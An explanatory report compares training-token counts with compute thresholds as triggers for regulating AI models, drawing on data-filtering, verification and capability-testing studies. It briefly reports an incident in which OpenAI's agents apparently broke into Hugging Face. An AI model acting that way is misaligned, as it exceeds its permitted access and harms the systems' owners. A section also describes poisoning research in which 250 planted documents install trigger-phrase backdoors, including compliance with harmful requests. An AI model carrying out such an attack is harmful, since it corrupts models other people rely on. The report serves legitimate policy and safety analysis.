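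In a similar experiment, Anthropic researchers filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with equal numbers of examples. To make up for the removed documents, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

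This effect is smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and it is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the text they removed. When they added a second check to their filter, using a larger model that had been the best at recognising hazardous text in artificial examples, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. Real web documents differ from artificial ones, and it is not obvious in advance which text teaches a model something dangerous.

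### Filtering single words instead of whole documents

A document about farming may contain two sentences on disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out only the relevant tokens and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because models small enough for their budget can't do anything truly dangerous. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one method, the model still saw those tokens during training but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they were also replaced with a placeholder.

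Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then compared them with models trained on unfiltered data. When they replaced only the medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

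At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Rathi and Radford used, compute rises with the square of the token count, so a factor of 7,000 in compute is a factor of about 84 in tokens. The largest filtered model processed roughly 36 billion tokens but learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would from about 430 million. That unfiltered model would be smaller than the smallest one in the main comparison, so the factor of 7,000 is best taken as a rough order of magnitude.

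On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their biology scores fell slightly, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with model size. If that trend continues, the token count will increasingly overstate a filtered model's hazardous knowledge as training runs grow.

A model can learn a surprising amount from a little text, so precise filtering helps. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English training documents because a few of them quoted French phrases. A filter that misses scattered passages may therefore leave a good deal of knowledge in the training data. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through.

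### What a filter can't keep out

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues add that an AI system with a search tool may offer a person limited extra help, because the person could use the same tool directly.

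Further training can also restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, much better than models that had learned the material and then received safety training. But 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of what the models had already processed, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs about $50. Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. WMDP's data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

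O'Brien, one of the study's two lead authors, wrote on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for models whose weights anyone can download. In O'Brien's view, aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models become more capable.

Developers may be able to make the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text, but regularly added steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. The extra steps also complicate a token count, because they increase the amount of text the model processes while reducing its medical knowledge.

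Filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from tendencies such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests. They tested a model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. When given a few examples in the prompt, it complied with harmful requests more readily than its unfiltered counterpart.

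Filtering training data is harder to apply to hacking than to biology. A developer can remove virology papers and still have a useful model, but a model that can't read code, find faults and write programs is not much use to a software company. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit hacking skills without damaging beneficial ones. If it can't, the content of training data will predict dangerous capabilities less well in cybersecurity than in biology.

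### Can a small model with the right data match a large one?

The case for looking at content predates these experiments. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that rules based on model size or compute overlook small models trained on well-chosen data. They think a model needs a certain size to become fluent in a language or another kind of output, but that beyond that size, better data improves its answers more than extra size does.

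One example of a smaller model outperforming a larger one comes from image segmentation, the task of outlining the objects in a picture. UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test where Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters also outperformed GPT-3.5 at answering questions after its developers trained it to use supplied documents. In a thought experiment, a model with trillions of parameters learns only from Shakespeare and so may never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

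None of these examples tests a dangerous capability. The first two show that a specialized model can beat a general one at the task it was built for. This is plausible for dangerous tasks too, but it needs separate evidence. Both examples also compare models by parameter count, so they provide little evidence about whether the better model had more or less training data.

The formula for repeated data shows how the Shakespeare example bears on data volume. Shakespeare's works run to about 900,000 words, or some 1.2 million tokens. A developer could report training on a trillion tokens by repeating the works more than 800,000 times, but by that formula they would never be worth more than about 20 million fresh tokens. No serious developer would do this. The leading general-purpose models all learn from broad collections of text, so the content of their data differs much less than the example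 suggests, unless their developers filter it.

Newer results support Gupta and colleagues' main point, at least for narrow skills. For instance, the smallest Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. *Deep Ignorance* and the Anthropic study have since tested the effect of content about hazardous subjects while holding model size constant, which the 2024 paper did not do.

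But the distilled model also shows that a small model can be trained on a lot of data. A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would cover this model, while the EU's compute threshold would not. A token threshold could therefore catch some of the cases that worry Gupta and colleagues, but it would also catch many harmless small models.

Gupta and colleagues also describe a limit to their approach. A model can combine harmless information into something sensitive, much as a student could use a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook to work out how to build a toy rocket. Filtering can't remove a conclusion that isn't in the data. As models get better at this kind of reasoning, inspecting their training data will reveal less about what they can do. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis rests on the state of the field in 2024, including an assumption that powerful models can't reason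 without having memorised data.

### Models of proteins and DNA

Specialised biological models are the clearest example of a possible hazard that a general token threshold would miss. They learn from protein or DNA sequences. Scientists use them to study diseases and design medicines, but the same abilities might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

Maiwald and colleagues' largest model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train by the usual formula, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It processed 315 billion tokens in training, about 3% of the 10 trillion at which the EU's highest band for text begins. A token threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover the 8-million-parameter version, which processed the same number of tokens but was far worse at the tasks.

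Developers of such models already use content filtering as their main safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. This substantially reduced the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss elsewhere.

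Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well this safeguard works as models grow. They trained models on the same number of tokens, with and without viral proteins. At 3 billion parameters, removing the viral proteins lowered the mutation score for viruses by 0.12 and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models gained 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins.

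Most of the average drop in performance came from a single family of viruses, the retroviruses, while the scores for some other families hardly changed. Removing a category of data does not guarantee that a model will perform equally poorly on everything in that category.

Anyone who had the missing sequences could also undo the safeguard cheaply, since restoring the lost performance took at most about $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. Researchers have found that further training Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes can improve some abilities with potential for misuse, but nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

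### How 250 documents can change a model

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by planting text in its training data, which researchers call poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their percentage of the training data. People used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage, so larger training sets would offer some protection.

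In "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples", researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Some of the training documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

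The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, so a large amount of later clean data may offer some protection.

The result shows that harmless data need not dilute the effect of harmful data. A model trained on 260 billion tokens was about as vulnerable to 250 harmful documents as one trained on 6 billion, so a regulator could not have used the token counts to tell which was more at risk. The result does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to design a weapon, because producing gibberish on cue is a simple habit and a dangerous scientific skill draws on a great deal of other knowledge.

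### General ability, a particular hazard and harm in the world

The evidence that data volume predicts general ability is solid for models of the same size and design, but much weaker across the models a regulator would have to compare, which differ in size and later training.

The claim that data volume predicts a particular hazard has weaker support. It fits the WMDP-Bio scores of open models of similar size, but volume can stop being predictive if a developer filters the data or builds a specialised model. Outsiders also can't easily judge how much filtering matters. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading developers that say they filter hazardous text from their training data, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Filtering is less likely to interfere in cybersecurity, so volume might be a somewhat better predictor there, though it would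 still predict hacking ability only as well as it predicts general ability.

These experiments all measure what models can answer or predict, so none of them supports the claim that volume predicts harm in the world. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes even capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. It recommends comparing what people can do with a model to what they could already do without it, and points out that harms such as discrimination can build up through wide use of ordinary systems.

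Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company whose decision to release a model raises the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by 0.01%. To estimate such a number, an analyst would have to model each step from the AI system's advice to a working weapon, including who would try, what else they would need and which safeguards might stop them. The number of training tokens contributes almost nothing to that estimate. It would be the same for a copy of the model that a company monitors on its own servers and a copy that anybody can download and retrain.

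## Is data volume a better or worse trigger than training compute?

Data volume is a worse trigger than training compute. Compute tracks capability more closely, is easier for outsiders to check, is harder for developers to game, and spares more small developers. The two are about equal in whether the developer knows the figure before deployment. However, compute thresholds have become less reliable since 2024, and a threshold based on token count would catch some capable models that the American compute threshold probably misses.

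### The case for compute

Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter Apertus models were trained on the same number of tokens, so a compute threshold can separate them but a token threshold can't.

Heim and Koessler rank 11 possible metrics, including the amount and quality of training data. They rate both data and compute as medium for correlation with risk. Compute scores higher on ease of measurement, difficulty of circumvention, external verification and correlation with cost.

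The equal rating for risk probably overstates how well token counts indicate risk. Heim and Koessler judge each metric with all the others held fixed, so the rating describes what happens when a developer gives the same model more data. Regulators have to compare models of different sizes, and token counts are a much worse indicator of risk in those comparisons. The rating also combines the amount of data with its quality. A token count alone would be easier to measure but would be a weaker indicator of risk. Heim and Koessler call this part of their analysis preliminary.

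Erben and colleagues consider only benchmark scores and training cost as alternatives to training compute, and don't assess data volume. They see little benefit in a cost threshold, which would measure the same thing as a compute threshold, but in money. Regulators would have to adjust it as computing gets cheaper, by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year, and decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

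Developers have a rough idea of their maximum compute 3 to 12 months before training, when they plan their infrastructure, and settle on an approximate amount of data 1 to 3 months before. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to the main training run, at most two weeks before it starts. Developers know both figures by then, so knowing the compute figure earlier makes little practical difference.

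Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be slow and expensive, and that many start-ups couldn't afford it. Regulators therefore need a threshold to decide which models to test, and compute is a natural choice because, unlike a token count, it closely follows cost.

### When smaller models beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her argument for policymakers. Cohere develops language models, so it has a stake in where regulators set thresholds, but the paper's examples are easy to check.

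Falcon 180B did worse than Llama 3 8B, a model with less than a twentieth as many parameters. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the Llama model on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the Llama model about 7 × 10²³. Ranking the two by tokens rather than compute therefore puts the better model first.

This is a point in favour of tokens, and it resembles the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla because Falcon had little data for its size. But the Llama model came out later and benefited from newer methods. Neither model reached 10²⁵ FLOP, so ranking them in the wrong order would not have affected who had to comply with the EU's rules.

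Most of Hooker's other reasons against compute thresholds also apply to token thresholds. Fine-tuning, distillation, longer reasoning and access to tools can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute or token count. Hooker also points out that risk depends on how people use a model, which neither number measures.

Erben and colleagues reply that a few strong small models are no reason to lower the threshold for everyone, because the EU can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it. The same argument would apply equally well to a token threshold. They respond to the criticism that 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are arbitrary by saying that regulators should choose whatever figure selects the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

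This second reply works much less well for tokens. Among the seven models compared earlier, from Model C to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compute varies by a factor of about 75 and token counts by a factor of less than 4. Model C has the highest token count of the seven but only 600 million parameters, so a regulator using token counts to find the most advanced model would start with it. Because token counts vary so little, small differences in how tokens are counted can also decide which models a threshold covers.

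### What happens when progress comes after pre-training?

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes a harder case for a compute trigger. Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use more compute for post-training. OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training, and GPT-5 used less total training compute than the older GPT-4.5.

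A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered the older one and missed its successor. Counting tokens doesn't solve this problem. Compute can at least be totaled in the same units for reinforcement learning and pre-training, but reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, whose tokens are hard to compare with those of ordinary text.

A count of pre-training tokens leaves out reinforcement learning, and so does pre-training loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set themselves common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted this limitation of pre-training loss.

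In 2025, Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would become useless if developers kept reusing the same base models and improving them with little additional compute. They saw no sign of this at the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are now at least partial signs of it, although large reinforcement learning runs have come to require a lot of compute too. If the trend continued, a threshold for pre-training tokens would fail first, because every new version built on the same base model has the same pre-training token count.

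### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, including models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

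The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the word "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. McCandlish's statement therefore doesn't show that the strongest models fall below the American threshold.

The 10²⁶ compute threshold misses models that regulators would want to examine. McCandlish gave the example of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was outside regulation because the rules relied on this threshold alone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that SB 53 did not apply to the incident.

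When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10²⁵-FLOP threshold, arguing that it would burden smaller developers and help rich ones, which can afford to comply (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). According to the article, the leading models are at about 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the threshold. That figure is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's, unless it refers only to the largest models or to other companies.

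Sacks has a point about cost. At the rate of decline that Erben and colleagues give, the price of 10²⁵ FLOP would have fallen from about $7 million in 2024 to about $4 million in 2026, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But Anthropic's recommendation is for large developers, and a law can exempt smaller ones with a revenue test, as California already does for its strictest rules.

A token threshold would make the problem Sacks describes much worse. A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would cover the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, and the compute to train that model would cost less than $80,000 at the same 2026 price. Without a revenue test, such a rule would apply to university groups and hobbyists with a modest grant.

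However, the same threshold would cover Claude Opus 5 whether or not its training took 10²⁶ FLOP, since Anthropic puts the model in the EU's highest band for text data. It would also cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training compute is just under 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula. V4-Pro's mixture-of-experts design reduces compute but leaves the token count unchanged, so a token threshold is less affected by this kind of efficiency gain than a compute threshold.

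Regulators could get much of that benefit by lowering the compute threshold instead. Among the seven models compared earlier, a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover V4-Pro and the larger Apertus model but not SmolLM3 or Model C.

### How many models would each threshold cover?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They then estimated the share that goes into training released models, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

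| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecasts rely on a database of notable models that leaves out many lesser-known ones, so the true numbers could be higher. They could also be lower if other developers, like Anthropic, are getting better results from less compute than outsiders assumed. A low count would then not be reassuring, because it would leave out capable models.

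Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier workload. Erben and colleagues object that developers couldn't be sure in advance where the threshold would be, and that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it.

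A moving threshold would be of little use for tokens. Model C has the most of any model in the earlier comparison, at 36 trillion, and all seven models would be above a tenth of that, which is 3.6 trillion.

Experts also disagree about whether to raise or lower a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler explain that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given capability takes less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small developers can reach it. Erben and colleagues suggest raising the threshold in step with the largest training runs, which grow four- to fivefold a year, and lowering it only as a last resort, since a lower threshold would also cover many old models.

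Anthropic's figures strengthen the case for lowering the American threshold, because they suggest that at least one leading developer's compute has not grown as expected even though its models have kept improving. The same dilemma applies to token thresholds, since better data and methods reduce the amount of text a model needs.

### What does it cost to stay below the threshold?

The corrected Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough idea of how much capability a developer would lose by staying below a data or compute threshold. Suppose a developer plans to spend 10²⁶ FLOP training a model with about 1 trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, the best combination for that budget according to the formula.

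A developer training a model with about 10²⁶ FLOP could avoid a threshold of 10 trillion tokens by training on 9.9 trillion and enlarging the model to 1.7 trillion parameters, without changing the total compute. To avoid a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to use a tenth of the compute.

| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Increase in predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
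| Avoid the token threshold | 1.7 trillion | 9.9 trillion | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 0.001 |
| Avoid the compute threshold | 0.3 trillion | 5.3 trillion | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 0.03 |

Avoiding the compute threshold raises the predicted loss about 30 times as much as avoiding the token threshold, because a developer that stays under the token threshold can still spend its compute on a larger model. The exact numbers are uncertain because the models compared here are far larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

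The larger model needed to stay under the token threshold would use about 60% more compute for every token it processed in use. A company with millions of customers might therefore find it cheaper to comply than to avoid the threshold. A developer that planned to run its model only internally, or to release it for others to run, would have less reason to comply.

The developer could also change its tokeniser, which would lower the token count without changing the model's size or the text. Nothing comparable works for compute. A developer can underreport compute or split the work between several cloud companies, but both amount to concealing the training run.

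### Checking a compute figure

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and usually a contract with a cloud company. All of these leave records. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to turn the records into an estimate of compute. One is the familiar formula based on parameters and tokens. The other uses the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

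Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60% for language models. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If a developer runs 4,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total compute is 4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two methods usually agree to within a factor of about two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask developers for both estimates and treat an implausibly large gap, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of false reporting. They prefer the hardware method as the main one because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design.

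Regulators could then compare these estimates with a third one based on electricity use, or with billing records from cloud companies. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rents and how the chips are connected, which is a good indication of whether the customer is training a large model. To find undeclared training runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They could also track chip sales or look for large data centres in satellite images.

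All of these checks have gaps. A developer that falsifies its documents consistently can make both estimates agree. Some AI developers own their data centres or have close ties to the cloud company that would be reporting on them. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need the help of other governments there.

The checks also get harder as the threshold falls. At 40% utilisation, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, while a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes about 3,200. The revoked US executive order required companies to report computing clusters with peak speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to 100,000 H100s. A company could have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model in three months on a cluster a third of that size.

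backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because secret projects will be easier to hide if smaller clusters are enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir_Nesov is less worried and argues that the most dangerous capabilities may still need larger training runs.

### Checking a token count

A data set leaves far fewer traces than training compute does. At 4.45 bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens of English text take up about 45 terabytes, which would fit on two or three large hard drives. Anyone with access can copy the data without affecting the original, and a developer can delete it after training.

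Regulators can still estimate the number of tokens by rearranging the formula for compute:

D ≈ C / (6 × P)

If the model trained on the 4,000 chips has 100 billion parameters, its training run used about 23 trillion tokens. A developer that declared 9 trillion would need to explain the gap, which is larger than the usual factor of two, but a declaration of 12 trillion would be within the margin. The method can therefore expose a large lie, but it can't show which side of a 10-trillion-token threshold a model is on when the count is close to it.

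The developer might also have an innocent explanation for a gap. If it used a third of its compute for reinforcement learning, pre-training would account for only about 15 trillion tokens. A dishonest developer could overstate the number of parameters and understate the number of tokens by the same factor, leaving the compute unchanged. Inspectors could catch this by counting the parameters in the model itself, but they would also need to know how many the model uses for each token.

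The calculation also requires a reliable compute figure. A regulator that had one could apply a compute threshold directly and would gain little from converting the figure into a less informative number.

Verifying the data itself takes much more access. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data", in which the developer gives an inspector the data in the order it was used, the training code and copies of the model saved at intervals. The inspector can rerun short stretches of training and check that each leads from one saved copy to the next. If the developer has left out a large part of the data, the reruns won't match the saved copies.

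The inspector can also use the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. If a passage was used in a given stretch of training, the model should predict it unusually well at the end of that stretch. Small additions of undeclared text would be hard to detect this way, which is a serious problem for a regulator looking for hazardous material but not for one enforcing a threshold of trillions of tokens.

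The main obstacle is that the inspector needs the data, code and intermediate models, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. In 2025, Erben and colleagues described a related scheme by Shavit in which chips would log their activity for inspectors to examine. It could reveal both underreported and undeclared training runs, but the technology did not yet exist, and it would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers and developers around the world.

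### How good are the public summaries?

The summaries that the AI Act requires are the only systematic public source on the size of training sets, so their quality matters for any token threshold. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin has been grading them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which applies 242 measures of transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

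When they searched in January 2026, they found only five summaries. By December, AIAL had graded 64 of the 80 it knew of.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The companies whose models most concern regulators are generally not the ones that document their data best. The highest grades mostly went to smaller European developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss group behind Apertus. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+. Phi-4 came last with a D and an F.

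AIAL also reported in August that most providers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so an outsider can't work out which web pages they started from, let alone how many tokens remained after filtering. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A good grade doesn't prove that the reported size is true, because AIAL works from published documents and can't count the tokens in a private data set. It reports that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply with the duty to publish, but such an investigation can find a summary missing or vague without testing its figures. The summaries could help a regulator spot a model worth asking about, but they are too weak a basis for enforcing a threshold.

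The table compares the two triggers on the five tests.

| Test | Training compute | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Does it track capability? | Moderately, but less well as algorithms and post-training improve | Well for models of the same size and design, poorly across different sizes |
| Is it known before deployment? | Yes, with a rough upper limit 3 to 12 months before training | Yes, roughly one to three months before training |
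| Can outsiders verify it? | Approximately, from chips, electricity and cloud records | Approximately, by working back from compute and parameters, and directly only with access to the data |
| Is it hard to game? | Fairly hard, since using less compute usually means a weaker model | No, since a larger model or a different tokeniser can lower the count at little cost in capability |
| Does it spare small developers? | Mostly, though 10²⁵ FLOP cost only about $4 million in 2026 | No, since 10 trillion tokens covers models that cost under $80,000 to train |

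## Could capability tests make data and compute thresholds unnecessary?

Capability tests could replace data and compute thresholds for deciding what a developer must do before releasing a model. They can't replace thresholds entirely, because some duties begin before there is a finished model to test, and thorough tests are too expensive to run on every model. The usual proposal is for regulators to use an inexpensive input measure to choose which models to test, then set developers' duties based on the results. A token count could help with that choice, though not as well as compute.

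### How a capability trigger works

To write a capability trigger, a regulator chooses a set of tests, sets a threshold score and attaches duties to it. For example, a law might require a developer to protect a model against theft and watch for users who try to misuse it if the model correctly answers more than 60% of a set of questions on hazardous biology.

Capability tests vary enormously in the time and labor they require. Running the 868 usable questions of WMDP-Bio through a 32-billion-parameter model, at an assumed 200 tokens each, takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly half a minute on one H100. Measuring how much a model helps people in practice is much harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a simulation in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack with and without access to a model, and evaluators measure how much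 the model raises their success rate. This trial measures risk more directly than a quiz does, but it needs volunteers and expert supervisors, so no regulator could run one for every new model.

The EU AI Act already has a capability trigger, its test for high-impact capabilities, which officials can assess with benchmarks. Because the Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a better one. That keeps the number of regulated models manageable. But under a purely relative test, a model that could help someone build a weapon could eventually drop out of the upper tier as stronger models come out, even though it is no safer than before.

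The comparison also needs a scale for ranking models with different strengths. The Joint Research Centre commissioned a study on using capability benchmarks for this, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*.

One way to build such a scale is to combine many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives every model a capability score, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D. It assumes that a model's result on a benchmark is roughly

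1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply results on that benchmark improve with capability. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as the results of other models link the tests.

Epoch AI publishes scores of this kind as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, and o3, released four months later, scored 147.1. The 90% range for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, so it would have been unclear whether o1 met a legal threshold of 143.

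Developers' safety frameworks mostly use absolute capability levels. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and use biological or similar weapons. OpenAI distinguishes High capabilities, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from Critical ones, which could open up new routes. It requires safeguards before release for High capabilities, and also during development for Critical ones.

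*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company also uses a combined index to check whether AI development is speeding up in a way that could indicate a dangerous feedback loop. Anthropic found an acceleration but attributed it to advances by human researchers. Such a result can't trigger duties automatically, because someone has to judge what caused it, and under a voluntary framework the developer makes that judgment.

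### What tests catch that token counts miss

A capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. A mathematics test detects the large gains that DeepSeek-R1 and s1 made after pre-training, which a threshold set in trillions of tokens would miss.

Tests can also clear a model that a token or compute threshold would cover, such as one whose developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. Such a threshold does not account for this filtering. Under a capability trigger, filtering might spare the developer some duties, which would give it a reason to filter.

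Regulators could also use tests to decide when a modified model needs to be reviewed again. Counting the added tokens doesn't work, since a few million tokens can matter more than a few billion. The Joint Research Centre's collection includes a proposal to classify modified models as new ones if their behaviour has changed.

### Late results and weak testing

A test of the finished model comes too late for some purposes. A developer has to secure a model against theft while still training it, and may use it internally for months before release. A regulator could require tests of saved copies during training, for example each time the compute doubles, and set the legal threshold somewhat below the level of capability that would be dangerous. But a schedule based on compute can miss improvements from post-training, such as R1-Zero's during reinforcement learning, so the regulator would have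 to require tests during that stage too.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. The s1 model scored 50.0% when it stopped thinking by itself and 56.7% when the researchers made it continue, so a legal threshold of 55% would have covered it only under the second method. Testers can get closer to a model's limits by giving it tools, more time and some further training. Further training is particularly important for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can easily restore knowledge that the developer filtered out.

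Benchmarks can also become stale within months of release, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026). The formula above shows the effect. If a is 0.1, models with capability scores of 147 and 157 get about 94% and 98% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 120, so they look nearly equal. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, they get about 43% and 67%.

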